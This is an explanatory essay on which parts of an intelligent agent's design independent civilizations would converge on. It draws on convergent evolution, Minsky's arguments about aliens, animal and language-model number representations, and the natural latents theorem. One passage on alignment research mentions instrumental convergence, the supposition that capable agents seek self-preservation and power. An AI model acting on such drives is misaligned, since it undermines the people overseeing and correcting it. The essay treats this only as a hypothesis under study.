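# Which parts of an intelligent agent's design would independent civilizations converge on

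## What convergence means and what counts as independent evidence

Convergence occurs when the same feature arises independently more than once because similar pressures favour it. Biologists use the term for wings, eyes and body shapes that evolved more than once, and it applies to minds as well. If intelligent agents arose several times without contact, through evolution or engineering, some parts of their designs would probably match and others would not. Scientists interested in extraterrestrial life have argued since the 1960s about which parts would match. Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, took up the question later because several of their predictions assume that certain features appear in any sufficiently capable agent.

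Suppose that two civilizations, on planets of different stars and unaware of each other, each build a machine that perceives its surroundings, learns and acts. An engineer who could open both machines might compare them part by part:

- Concepts: the categories into which an agent sorts what it meets, such as "object", "three" or "cause". Many of them are abstractions, summaries that keep what is useful for prediction and drop the rest.
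- Learned representations: the internal patterns of activity by which a brain or network encodes an input.
- Brain organisation: the layout and wiring of the parts that do the processing.
- World model: internal information from which the agent can predict what its actions will do.
- Reward learning: the process that makes an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out before.
- Planning: the comparison of possible courses of action before the agent takes one.
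- Goal structure: how the agent's goals fit together, for example as one consistent ranking or as several competing drives.
- Final goals: what the agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach another goal.
- Value pointers: the mechanisms that tie the agent's motivation to particular things or concepts in its world model.

The main dispute is whether civilizations would converge as much on the parts that determine what an agent wants as on the parts that determine what it knows. They could converge on one and not the other. A hawk and a hare, for example, may know the same meadow equally well but want opposite things to happen in it.

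### Sharks, dolphins and the backbone

Sharks descend from early fish and dolphins from four-legged mammals, yet they have very similar bodies, as did ichthyosaurs, which were marine reptiles. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, use this case to distinguish three parts of convergence. The attractor is the state towards which lineages move, here the shared body shape. The selection pressure is the need for speed and energy efficiency under the laws of fluid dynamics. The basin of convergence is the range of starting points and conditions from which that pressure pulls a lineage towards the attractor. In this case, the basin is roughly hunting fish in water in a certain way.

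Resemblance alone does not establish convergence. Many animals have hooves, but according to Kulveit and Hadshar, they inherited them from a common ancestor. Biologists call this kind of similarity homology. It shows that hooves are not a serious handicap, but it is not evidence that unrelated animals would also evolve them.

Convergent features also have preconditions. The detailed shark-like body depends on a backbone, which evolved only once. Lobsters and octopuses, which have no backbone, hunt in the same seas but look nothing like sharks. This dependence on accidents of history or design that could have gone otherwise is called contingency, and it is compatible with convergence. *Contingency*, a follow-up essay from the same research group, proposes always asking what a feature is contingent *on*. Its main example is trees, which evolved many times but only among vascular plants, the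 plants with internal tissue for carrying water. Vascular plants arose once, some 420 to 430 million years ago. Trees were to be expected once vascular plants existed, but nobody can say whether they would have evolved otherwise.

The answer also depends on how finely one describes the feature. Squid have a streamlined spindle shape despite having no backbone, as Powell and Mariscal (2015) note in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*. The spindle therefore has a wide basin, while the more specific dolphin-like body, known only among vertebrates, has a narrow one. Powell and Mariscal apply this distinction to the biologist George McGhee's prediction that any large, fast swimmers in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa would look very similar to a porpoise or a shark. Hardly anyone would object if this means only that the swimmers would be streamlined, but the evidence from Earth does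 not support the claim that they would share other features of a porpoise. Claims about minds have the same ambiguity, since two agents are much more likely to share the ability to predict the consequences of their actions than to store those predictions in the same format.

Kulveit and Hadshar point out that much AI alignment research assumes convergence, often without saying so. Examples include the assumptions that intelligent systems end up with coherent goals, that agents with very different final goals will all seek self-preservation and power (instrumental convergence), and that different minds settle on the same concepts (the natural abstraction hypothesis). They suggest that in each case the basin may not extend to advanced AI, or the pressure to converge may be one of many and so have only a weak effect. Their example is agency. It appears in many animals, but predicting what most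 animals do requires knowing their habits and instincts as well as their goals. Their preliminary guess is that coherence requires a lot of information processing, and that its benefits often do not justify this.

### Gould, Conway Morris and the tape of life

Since at least 1989, when the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould published *Wonderful Life*, biologists have disagreed about how far evolution repeats itself. Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, and replaying it. He argued that early extinctions were close to a lottery, that small early differences grow into large later ones, and that the human mind would probably not reappear in a thousand replays. Much of his material came from the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed. According to the University of Cambridge's profile *Simon Conway Morris*, Conway Morris's work on that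 bed laid the foundation for the book. But Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, takes the opposite view, arguing that evolution has "surprisingly few choices" and would inevitably produce something very like a human. He cites many features that evolved more than once, including flight, which he thinks evolved at least twice among the dinosaurs related to birds, and the overall form of insects' scent-detecting proteins, which light-detecting proteins share despite having a separate origin.

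Laboratory replays have not settled the matter. In a long-running experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, one of twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* gained the ability to feed on citrate after more than 30,000 generations. The experimenters took this to demonstrate historical contingency. Conway Morris accepts that the mutations were a matter of luck but calls the result "of only parochial relevance", since the vast majority of other microbes can use citrate anyway. Both readings seem right, at different scales. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) contrasts selection's power to find the few good solutions with the effects of rare events and the order in which mutations happen to appear. Losos, quoted in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life*, thinks adding to the lists of cases on either side is no longer useful and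 would rather ask why convergence occurs sometimes and not at other times.

Gould's position was also milder than many of his critics thought. Powell and Mariscal show that he accepted physical limits on the form of organisms and expected a good deal of repetition among relatives, which inherit the same ways of building a body. He denied that the specific details would recur across most possible histories, and a count of repeated inventions is not enough to refute that claim.

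### One civilization and three substitutes

We know of only one civilization, so we can't compare several to find out what independent civilizations have in common. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, makes this point against the astronomers Frank Drake and Carl Sagan, who saw a general trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Sagan expected to find "functional equivalents" of humans elsewhere, meaning any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes. Lineweaver objects that humans are the only known members of this category, which excludes even our close relatives. He argues that the supposed trend comes from choosing the trait in which humans are extreme and tracing it backwards, a method that would also show a 200-million-year trend towards longer noses if applied to elephants.

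A single case is also poor evidence that a feature is unlikely to evolve again. One commenter in the discussion of *Contingency* observes that a very useful feature might evolve once and spread so fast that it leaves no room for a second attempt. It would then appear in every replay of evolution, but only once in each. Lineweaver concedes that existing heads may have suppressed the evolution of later ones. Even if human intelligence as a whole is a fluke, its components need not be, which is a good reason to consider the parts of an agent separately. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) holds that the basic tool kit of intelligence was spread across the animal kingdom before humans appeared, and that most differences between species are differences of degree.

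Three kinds of indirect evidence stand in for the missing civilizations.

Animal lineages that separated long ago, such as birds and mammals, show what selection has actually produced in a physical world over very long periods. Evolution worked on ways of processing information as well as on bodies, so Kulveit and Hadshar expect it to be informative about AI despite the large differences. But all these animals belong to one history of life. Lineweaver estimates that the lineages that "independently" evolved eyes have been separate for only about 500 million of some 4 billion years, or 12%. Before that, they were a single lineage, building up one stock of genes and cellular machinery.

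Separately trained neural networks come closer to a rerun of evolution. Biologists cannot repeat the Cambrian, but an experimenter can train the same network a hundred times from different random starting points, then change the data, the architecture or the training objective one at a time and see which similarities survive. However, humans build all the networks and supply most of the data, so a match between networks may be real but, as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* warns, may not survive a change in architecture or training pressure.

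Theorems can provide evidence about convergence without relying on history. A proof that every agent able to do X must contain Y applies to aliens as well as humans. However, it applies only to agents that can do X, and it does not establish how often such agents arise. It also usually establishes Y only in an abstract sense. For instance, it may show that certain information could in principle be extracted from the agent's behaviour, but not how the agent works internally.

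### A test of independence

Similarity is evidence of convergence only to the extent that the origins were independent, and physical separation does not guarantee independence. *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same specialised body types. Some biologists thought this refuted Gould, but Powell and Mariscal disagree because the lizards began with nearly the same developmental machinery, so the repetition may come from what they inherited. They call this "Gouldian repetition" and reserve "true convergence" for matches that do not depend on an inherited accident. The number of repetitions does not distinguish the two. Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times among insects and spiders, but it presumably would not evolve on a planet without ants.

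The same caution applies to the genetic evidence. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, reports that similar traits in distinct groups have often evolved through independent mutations in the same genes, and treats this as a challenge to the view that a replay of evolution would turn out differently. The finding does challenge that view for replays of the recent past, but it carries less weight for aliens, because two lineages can mutate the same gene only if both inherited it from a common ancestor.

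Similar traits can still count as independent evidence when the lineages share an inherited ingredient. A gene called *Pax-6* triggers eye development in animals as distantly related as vertebrates and arthropods, but Powell and Mariscal argue that their eyes are not a single invention. Gene manipulation studies show that *Pax-6* starts eye development but is not responsible for the specific structures, such as the lens and the retina, on which the claim of convergence rests. Whether shared ancestry produced the similar structures is a better test of independence than Lineweaver's 12%, which measures only how long the lineages have been separate.

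Their argument generalises into a test that works for machines as well as animals. Given two agents with a matching feature, one asks:

1. What do their origins have in common, apart from the problem that the feature solves?
2. Does that common factor produce the match, so that the match would disappear without it?
3. Is the common factor an accident of one history, or would almost any origin include it?

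A match between designs is weak evidence of convergence if it comes from an accidental common factor, meaning one that other civilizations might not share. Eyes evolved repeatedly partly because of sunlight, but they still count as evidence because a great many planets have starlight. Common ancestry is the standard accidental factor, and AI has three more.

Shared training data is the hardest source of similarity to judge, because its importance depends on what the models learn from it. Two language models trained on the same web pages will both have a concept of an apology, but this is evidence about people and says very little about minds in general. Shared data is less of an objection when two vision networks both learn to pick out solid objects, because any creature of roughly our size would encounter the same regularity. Architecture can also produce a match if it makes one solution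 much easier to learn than the others, which researchers can check by training a differently built network. Designers also read each other's papers, reuse each other's code and sometimes train one model on the outputs of another. Features that spread in this way are effectively homologous. A hundred models with the same data, architecture and borrowed methods may therefore amount to little more than one independent origin.

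### Possible, favoured and required

Arguments about convergence often conflate three claims of different strength. The weakest is that an agent can have a given feature, which a single example is enough to prove. Humans show that a mind can build radio telescopes, but we can't infer from this how many other minds do. Similarly, if an agent could in principle have any final goal, it would not follow that all final goals are equally likely to arise.

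A stronger claim is that selection, or training, favours the feature. Repeated independent origins are the right evidence for this, even if most lineages never evolve the feature. According to Powell and Mariscal, most of the roughly 70 animal lineages with simple eyespots never evolved an eye with a distinct lens, yet the image-forming eye is still among their best cases of robust convergence. Even a few true convergences are evidence against the view that nothing important and specific would recur.

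The strongest claim is that no agent could be competent without the feature. Finding the feature repeatedly cannot establish this, because an untried alternative may work equally well. Bats, for example, can find their way using echoes, without forming images from light. A claim of necessity needs an argument that covers all the alternatives, which a theorem can provide.

Selection may also seldom favour what competence requires. Even if every agent that plans well needs a world model, such agents might be very rare in the universe. The biologist Ernst Mayr reminded Sagan that bacteria and their single-celled relatives have flourished for some three billion years without evolving high intelligence.

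## Number, objects and causes in Minsky's argument about aliens

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that humans and aliens could probably converse, if the aliens wanted to, because both would think in similar ways. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems of new kinds, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships, and to solve them quickly. Flight took something like a trillion bird-years to evolve, whereas people needed only hundreds of person-years to work out how to fly, so a bird does not count as intelligent merely because it flies.

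His case rests on two principles, which he called economics and sparseness.

### Economics: why a mind would need objects and causes

Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. According to Minsky's economics principle, it can cope with these limits only by representing its situation and working on the representation, so every intelligence must develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. The idea of an object helps it manage space and the things that fill it, and the idea of a goal helps it manage time. He thought both ideas evolve easily and seem to have no easily evolved alternatives.

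Minsky argues that minds divide scenes into objects so that they can reuse what they remember. A scene with 50 features has 2^50 subsets, about a quadrillion. An animal that remembered scenes only as wholes would never meet the same one twice, so nothing it learned would apply again. If it groups features into objects, some of those groups recur. Minsky considers the objection that aliens might perceive each scene as a single flow rather than as separate things. He replies that this would be too inefficient. A mind that separates things can apply all its machinery to each of them in turn, whereas a hologram-like memory would recognise a scene only if it almost exactly matched an earlier one.

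Minsky argued similarly for causes. Calling x the cause of Y means, roughly, that x is a feature that helps predict which actions will lead to Y. When many small influences add up, the number of combinations grows exponentially and prediction becomes infeasible. The agent then has to describe the situation in parts, chosen so that each action's effects stay mostly within one part. Minsky suspected that human grammar reflects this search for causes, since English speakers supply the subject "it" even in "it will rain".

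He expected any intelligent alien to have seven ingredients:

- subgoals, which break a hard problem into easier ones;
- sub-objects, which allow descriptions in terms of parts and their relations;
- cause-symbols, which explain how things change;
- memories of similar problems;
- economics, meaning the efficient allocation of scarce resources;
- planning, which organises the work before the details;
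- self-awareness, which lets the problem-solver look after its own welfare.

These arguments make it plausible that selection would favour some grouping of features and some notion of cause, but they do not establish that two minds would choose the same groups. Formal work on natural abstractions addresses that problem, and researchers have since examined the claim about causes more rigorously using theorems on causal models. Minsky did not claim to have shown that the ingredients are required. He saw no way to prove that every intelligence must solve problems by making measurable progress towards a goal, but he knew of no other idea with comparable power.

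### Sparseness: the Turing machine search and the missing 4

The sparseness principle is a more precise claim about why different searches would find the same ideas. Minsky argued that anything resembling certain ideas is either identical to them or vastly more complicated, so searches that start with simple possibilities will find the same ones. He worked through only one example, arithmetic.

Part of Minsky's evidence was an experiment with Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite set of rules. He set out to explore all possible machines by writing down every set of rules, one after another. The number of machines grows exponentially with the number of rules, so he and his student Daniel Bobrow got through only the first few thousand. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps. The few that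 did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer, which is the "add one" step from which the whole numbers are built. Machines that count in a similar but different way must exist, but Minsky concluded that even the simplest would be so complicated that a mind would find many ordinary counters first.

Minsky's explanation for the result was that there are few small sets of rules, although a small set can generate an enormous body of consequences. Most large bodies of consequences therefore have no simple rules behind them, so a slightly different set of simple rules usually can't produce the same body with a single consequence changed.

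Arithmetic shows this if we delete the number 4. Counting now goes 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10. The number after 3 is 5, so 2 + 2 = 5, which makes 5 an even number, along with 7 and 9. Ordinary arithmetic says 5 + 5 is 10, but if 5 is two twos, then 5 + 5 is four twos, and counting up in twos gives 2, 5, 7, 9. Keeping 10 as the answer either makes 9 and 10 the same number or breaks the link between adding and counting. Accepting 9 gives a consistent system, but it is ordinary arithmetic with the numbers renamed, so that 5 means what 4 used to mean, 6 means what 5 used to mean, and so on.

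Merging two numbers causes more problems. If 139 and 145 are equal, then 6 is zero and 4 + 5 = 3, a sum smaller than either of its parts. Mathematicians use such systems, and a clock face works in much the same way, but a shepherd could not use one to count a flock.

The deletion argument is convincing evidence that arithmetic is rigid, but the machine search is weaker evidence that minds would discover arithmetic. A few thousand machines is a small sample, and adding one is only a fragment of arithmetic. Which processes are simple also depends on how one writes them down. A Turing machine already works with separate symbols on separate squares of tape, which makes counting easy.

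Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and said that, for brevity, he was pretending things were clearer than they are. He only suspected that ideas about objects, causes and goals are as isolated as arithmetic. He thought that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, because they have many variants. He also thought that introspection is a poor guide to which ideas are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes very complex machinery. The arguments might hold only for early stages of mental evolution, while beings still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. We might not understand their later concerns, though Minsky hoped that even very advanced aliens would still keep accounts of space and time.

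### Number sense in birds and monkeys

Minsky's claim about number is the easiest to test on Earth. Ditz and Nieder (2020), in *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity*, cite evidence that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects can all tell sets apart by the number of items in them. In many tests of this ability, the animal only has to choose between more and fewer. Nieder (2020), in *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence*, describes a harder test, in which the animal sees some dots and, after a short delay, is rewarded for responding when the same number appears again. The experimenters vary the size, density and arrangement of the dots so that only their number is a reliable cue.

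Macaques and carrion crows both learned this task, and both obeyed Weber's law, under which the smallest difference an animal can detect is a constant fraction of the quantity. With a fraction of 0.5, an animal can just tell ten dots from about fifteen, and twenty from about thirty. For sets of two to five, Nieder reports an average fraction of 0.36 for two macaques and 0.49 for two crows. For sets of 4 to 30, the macaques averaged 0.55, as did 20 people who saw the dots too briefly to count them. The crows averaged 1.42, partly because their version of the task demanded less precision. The animal samples are tiny, but the law has held in many species.

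Recordings from single neurons show a closer match. In both monkeys and crows, some neurons fire most for a preferred number and less the further a number is from it. Neurons with higher preferred numbers respond to a wider range of numbers, and the response curves look symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances.

Kobylkov, Mayer and colleagues looked for number neurons in chicks 8 to 12 days old that had no training with numbers (*Number neurons in the nidopallium of young domestic chicks*, 2022). They found 53 among 471 recorded neurons, or 11%, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Earlier studies had found 14% in untrained adult monkeys and 12% in untrained adult crows. The chicks might still have learned something from repeatedly seeing the dots. But Lorenzi, Perrino and colleagues showed that newly hatched chicks with no visual experience spontaneously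 distinguish sets that differ in number by a ratio of one to three (*Innate responses to numerousness reveal neural activation in different brain regions*, 2024).

Neurons recorded in pigeons encode number differently from those recorded in crows and chicks. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium*, recorded from a visual region of the brain in two trained birds and found that 191 of 467 neurons responded to number. Most of these neurons fired steadily more as the number rose, and a minority fired steadily less, rather than preferring a particular number. The scale was again compressed, so that one and two were further apart than four and five. This code may belong to an earlier stage of visual processing, since the crow and chick recordings came from a region that handles more abstract tasks.

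Whether any of this is convergence depends on what the common ancestor could do. Bird and mammal brains have evolved separately for more than 320 million years, and their number neurons lie in regions that the two groups did not inherit from a common ancestor. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* treats such differences as support for independent origins but describes the question as unsettled. Kobylkov and colleagues point out that the match between crows and chicks is probably homology. For birds and mammals, they suggest that an ancient circuit may have judged continuous quantities such as total area, and that a more abstract sense of number may have evolved on top of it several times.

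Studies of artificial networks suggest that number neurons may also arise easily. Kobylkov and colleagues cite studies in which image-processing networks developed a similar proportion of number detectors, in one case before any training. If so, the detectors could appear repeatedly without much selection for counting. *Is 'number sense' a sense?* proposes instead that these neurons help an animal select one of several actions and are not part of a sensory system for quantity. The chick results are weak evidence against this, since the chicks only had to watch the screen.

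These results support Minsky's argument only in part. Distantly related animals do track number, but the sense they share is approximate. They find 9 and 10 hard to tell apart, although in arithmetic these differ by as much as 1 and 2. This number sense is a simple, widespread near-alternative to arithmetic that is good enough for comparing food patches, and Minsky's thesis made such an alternative unlikely. Ditz and Nieder regard true counting as unique to humans because it depends on symbols. On that view, exact arithmetic has no independent second origin among animals.

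### Number in language models

Language models handle exact numbers, and separately trained ones represent them in very similar ways. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families. A model converts each piece of text into an embedding, a list of values that it can compute with. Across the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999, these values rise and fall in waves. The researchers ranked each model's waves by strength, and the 63 strongest had the same frequencies in all eight models. The similarities between number embeddings also matched more closely across models than the similarities between embeddings of other, randomly sampled pieces of text, although the Phi models matched the rest less well.

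Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, traced these waves to how often each number occurs in the training text. The waves repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and they appear in models with very different architectures and in older systems that only learn word embeddings. They also appear in the raw counts, with no model involved. People presumably write multiples of 5 and 10 more often than their neighbours, and the embeddings reflect this habit.

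A better test is whether the embedding contains usable information about the number. Fu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each number's remainder after division by 10, with 0 meaning chance and 100 meaning a perfect score. They compared several networks trained on the same text. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 85, and Gated DeltaNet, a newer design that reads text in sequence, scored 78. The LSTM, an older sequential design, stayed at chance even though its ten-number wave was stronger than the Transformer's. When the researchers replaced the numbers in the text with random ones that had the same overall frequencies, the Transformer kept its waves but its score fell to chance. To encode remainders, the models had to learn from the words and other numbers around each number.

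The periods depend on how people write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained fresh models on addition alone, with no human prose, and varied the base. In base 10, a classifier could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from the models' embeddings. In base 15, it could read remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, it could read none, probably because 16 does not split into smaller factors that could be handled independently. In a separate experiment with decimal numbers, models that received every number as a single unit did not converge, and their embeddings varied with the training method and the random starting point. Models that had to add long numbers in three-digit chunks did converge, because each chunk of the answer is a remainder after division by 1,000.

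Shared numerals are therefore an accidental common factor. Models trained by a civilization that counted in fifteens would probably also represent numbers in waves, but with different periods. The animals represent quantity on a compressed scale and lose precision as numbers grow, whereas Štefánik and colleagues could recover a number's exact value over 90% of the time from most layers of most models. Brains and language models both represent number, but in different formats, and the models learned theirs from the writings of humans, who already knew arithmetic.

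### Atiyah's solitary jellyfish

All these animals and models come from a world of separate things. The mathematician Michael Atiyah doubted that number would occur to a mind that had never encountered separate things. In *Creation v Discovery* (Times Higher Education, 1995), a review of a debate between the mathematician Alain Connes and the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux, he imagined a vast, isolated jellyfish deep in the Pacific as the only intelligence on Earth. It would feel motion, temperature and pressure but would have nothing to count. In *Did we invent number theory?*, an interview recorded in 1997, he added that measurement, volume and pressure would be fundamental notions for such a being. He was arguing against Connes's view that whole numbers exist independently of any mind, which also supports the hope of using mathematics to talk to aliens. Atiyah thought that people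 create mathematical concepts from experience and then discover how those concepts are connected.

One reply is that arithmetic would be true whether or not the jellyfish knew it. The Big Questions' *jellyfish math* (2010) argues that the Earth would still have exactly one moon, and two would still be twice one. That may be a good answer to Atiyah's philosophy of mathematics, but it does not help Minsky, because it accepts that an intelligent creature might never come across numbers. According to *Atiyah's Jellyfish*, a culture may or may not take an interest in counting, but every culture that does will get the same sums.

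Other replies give the jellyfish something to count. *Atiyah's Jellyfish* suggests the jellyfish's own pulsations, which is reasonable because monkeys and crows can match the number of flashes in a sequence as well as the number of dots on a screen. A reader of The Big Questions proposed that the jellyfish could start with itself, then think of the set containing itself, then the set containing that set, and so on through all the whole numbers. Vukutu's *The mathematics of jellyfish leaves much to be desired* (2009) attributes a similar construction to an imaginary jellyfish called Jelly von Neumann.

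These replies show that the jellyfish could arrive at number, but not that it would. Numbers would need to be useful to it, or so simple that it stumbled on them. Minsky meant his machine search to support the second possibility, but his machines were already handling separate symbols. A mind that worked with continuous quantities might find different ideas simple. Some biological evidence supports separating countable from continuous quantities. *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes a proposal that countable number is only one part of a general system for magnitudes. If that is right, the jellyfish might have the rest of the system without that part.

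The jellyfish is a much less likely alien than it first appears, however, because natural selection needs a population of individuals that reproduce. An evolved mind would almost certainly have had parents, and probably rivals, food or predators as well. These exist in water too, and fish can tell different numbers of objects apart. Minsky was also concerned with aliens that build spaceships, and they would need to keep track of parts. Separate objects would be part of nearly every such being's origin, much as starlight is a common factor in the evolution of eyes. Atiyah himself found a world without individual objects hard to imagine.

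## Natural abstractions and when two minds must share a concept

Atiyah's jellyfish had nothing to count, but it could feel changes in temperature. Temperature is a better candidate than number for a concept that any mind would reach. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has used it as a model for shared concepts in general. Minsky left open whether two minds would divide the world into the same objects and causes. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that they mostly would, because the world can be divided well in only a limited number of ways.

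### Three claims about the world, minds and people

A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and a complete description would give the position and velocity of each. That description soon stops being useful for prediction, because every collision magnifies any small error in it. After many collisions, the only facts about the starting state that still help with prediction are those that cannot change. In a sealed, insulated box, these are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which together determine the temperature.

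*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) treats this as the pattern for concepts in general. Chaos and noise wipe out most details of a system before they affect anything far away, so a distant observer needs only a short summary of what survives. Greater intelligence would not change the summary much, because a mind that could not track every molecule would have to use the same few quantities we do.

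The hypothesis combines three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

The claims can fail separately. The world might allow several equally good sets of summaries, so different minds might settle on different ones, or most minds might agree on a set that humans have missed. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions but expects theorems to provide much of the support for convergence.

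Much of the case for abstractability comes from the success of science. A gear has a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. The speed of a sled could depend on anything from the weather to the phase of the moon, but an experimenter can reproduce it by controlling perhaps a dozen variables. One commenter in the discussion of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* replied that the social sciences are an exception, which weakens the case for human-compatibility because so many human concepts are about people. The same commenter noted that these examples show only that useful summaries exist, not that each system has a unique best one. Two minds could use different summaries that work equally well.

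Wentworth argues that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, meaning that none has others arbitrarily close to it. Not every mind has to use all of them. People on an island near the equator, for example, may never need the concept of snow. But two people who have the concept will not have slightly different versions of it, even if they define the word differently. Wentworth's evidence is that people can learn what a word means from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to choose among all the ways of grouping the world's atoms. This is good evidence that humans share a short list of candidate meanings, but weaker evidence about other minds, since humans also share a brain design and an evolutionary history.

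### Alice, Bob and the translation theorem

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can make the same predictions while describing the world in completely different terms. If minds can differ in this way, two agents could agree about everything that will happen and still share no concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that rule this out.

Two imagined agents, Alice and Bob, are Bayesian, meaning they reason with probabilities and update them on evidence. Their observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as detailed measurements from two corners of a box of gas. Alice and Bob agree on this division and on the probability of every possible combination of observations. Each explains the observations with a latent variable, a quantity that the agent infers but never directly observes. Alice's latent, A, and Bob's latent, B, may be entirely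 different quantities.

The theorem uses two conditions. A latent L satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ carry no further information about each other for someone who knows L:

P[X₁, X₂ | L] = P[X₁ | L] × P[X₂ | L]

It satisfies *redundancy* if either part of the observations is enough to work out L, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both is a natural latent. The temperature of a boxed gas at equilibrium comes close. A small chunk from anywhere in the box gives nearly the same estimate, and someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk.

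Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent A and Bob's latent B both satisfy mediation, since a good model should fully explain why its observations are related. They then prove that Alice can be sure A is a function of B, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if A is a natural latent. In that case, anyone who knew the value of B could in principle calculate A.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Because A satisfies redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both always equal A. Because B satisfies mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given B, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), since each is calculated from only one of them. But both equal A, so A is independent of itself given B. This is possible only if A has a single possible value once B is known, so B determines A.

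For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It satisfies mediation, because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If A has to be a function of every latent that Bob might use, it has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so A has to be a function of X₂ as well. Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

If Bob's latent is also natural, the argument works in both directions, so each latent determines the other. Alice and Bob then have the same concept under different names. Any latent that satisfies mediation contains all the information in a natural latent, and a natural latent contains everything that can be read from each part separately.

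Few latents outside mathematics meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell therefore measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip. The redundancy error, r, is the average number of bits that someone would still need in order to specify A after seeing only one part of the observations. The mediation error, m, is the amount of information that X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other for someone who knows B. If H(A | B) is the average number of bits needed to specify A for someone who knows B, then

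H(A | B) ≤ m + 2r

Small errors in the conditions therefore cause only small errors in translation. The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large chunks.

Despite this tolerance, the theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree exactly on their predictions. A June 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, listed in its *Natural Abstraction* index, is titled "Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures". A mixture here means predictions that allow a small probability of some quite different pattern. The requirement of exact agreement leaves a serious gap, since two real agents would never agree on every probability.

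### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, its bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips the coin in two batches, X₁ and X₂. The bias satisfies mediation perfectly, because once you know the bias, the first batch does not help you predict the second.

The bias satisfies redundancy only if the batches are large enough. The typical error in an estimate from n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true bias. For a roughly fair coin, this is about 0.016 with 1,000 flips and about 0.16 with 10. Two people who each saw a different batch of 1,000 might estimate the bias at 0.49 and 0.51. With only 10 flips each, their estimates could easily be 0.4 and 0.7, so neither batch would be enough to determine the bias accurately.

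Even a large batch cannot reveal the bias exactly, so Alice has to round it. Suppose A records only which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias, which takes 3.3 bits. After seeing one batch of 1,000 flips, Alice would still lack about 0.3 of those bits on average, mostly because the bias sometimes lies close to a boundary between two tenths. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, m is 0 and the bound is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 bits. Whatever Bob's latent is, it must therefore contain most of the information in Alice's.

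With batches of 10 flips, Alice would still lack more than 2 of the 3.3 bits. The bound rises above 4 bits, which is more than Alice's latent contained, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything. For example, Bob could use the first ten flips as his latent, and they would predict Alice's poorly.

The rounded bias no longer satisfies mediation exactly, because two large batches share some information about where the bias lies within its tenth. Coarser rounding makes a latent easier to recover from one batch, but the latent then explains less of the connection between the batches.

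Wentworth and Lorell work through an even coarser case, where the redundant quantity is which side came up more often in the first 1,000 flips. Someone who sees only the second 1,000 flips lacks just 0.058 bits about it on average, because the two batches disagree only when the coin is nearly fair. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the bias lacks at most about 0.12 bits.

### What the theorem leaves open

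The theorem does not guarantee that a natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are otherwise independent. Many pairs of observations are related more loosely. For instance, a parent's height helps predict a child's height, but no property of one exactly determines a property of the other.

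Nobody knows how many everyday concepts come close enough to qualify. Besides temperature, Wentworth and Lorell's examples are the bias of a die and any property of a changing system that persists while everything else about it gets scrambled. Trees are a harder case, because a leaf and a piece of bark may both reveal the species, but they also share the tree's age, its health and the effects of a dry summer. A latent would have to include all of this to satisfy mediation, but could include only what the leaf and the bark each reveal to satisfy redundancy. So "oak" may be a natural latent across many oaks but not across the parts of a single oak. Wentworth accepted a similar point in the discussion of the 2021 post. If the Earth were destroyed and only one tree survived, much of its DNA sequence would stop being a natural abstraction because it would no longer help predict anything far away.

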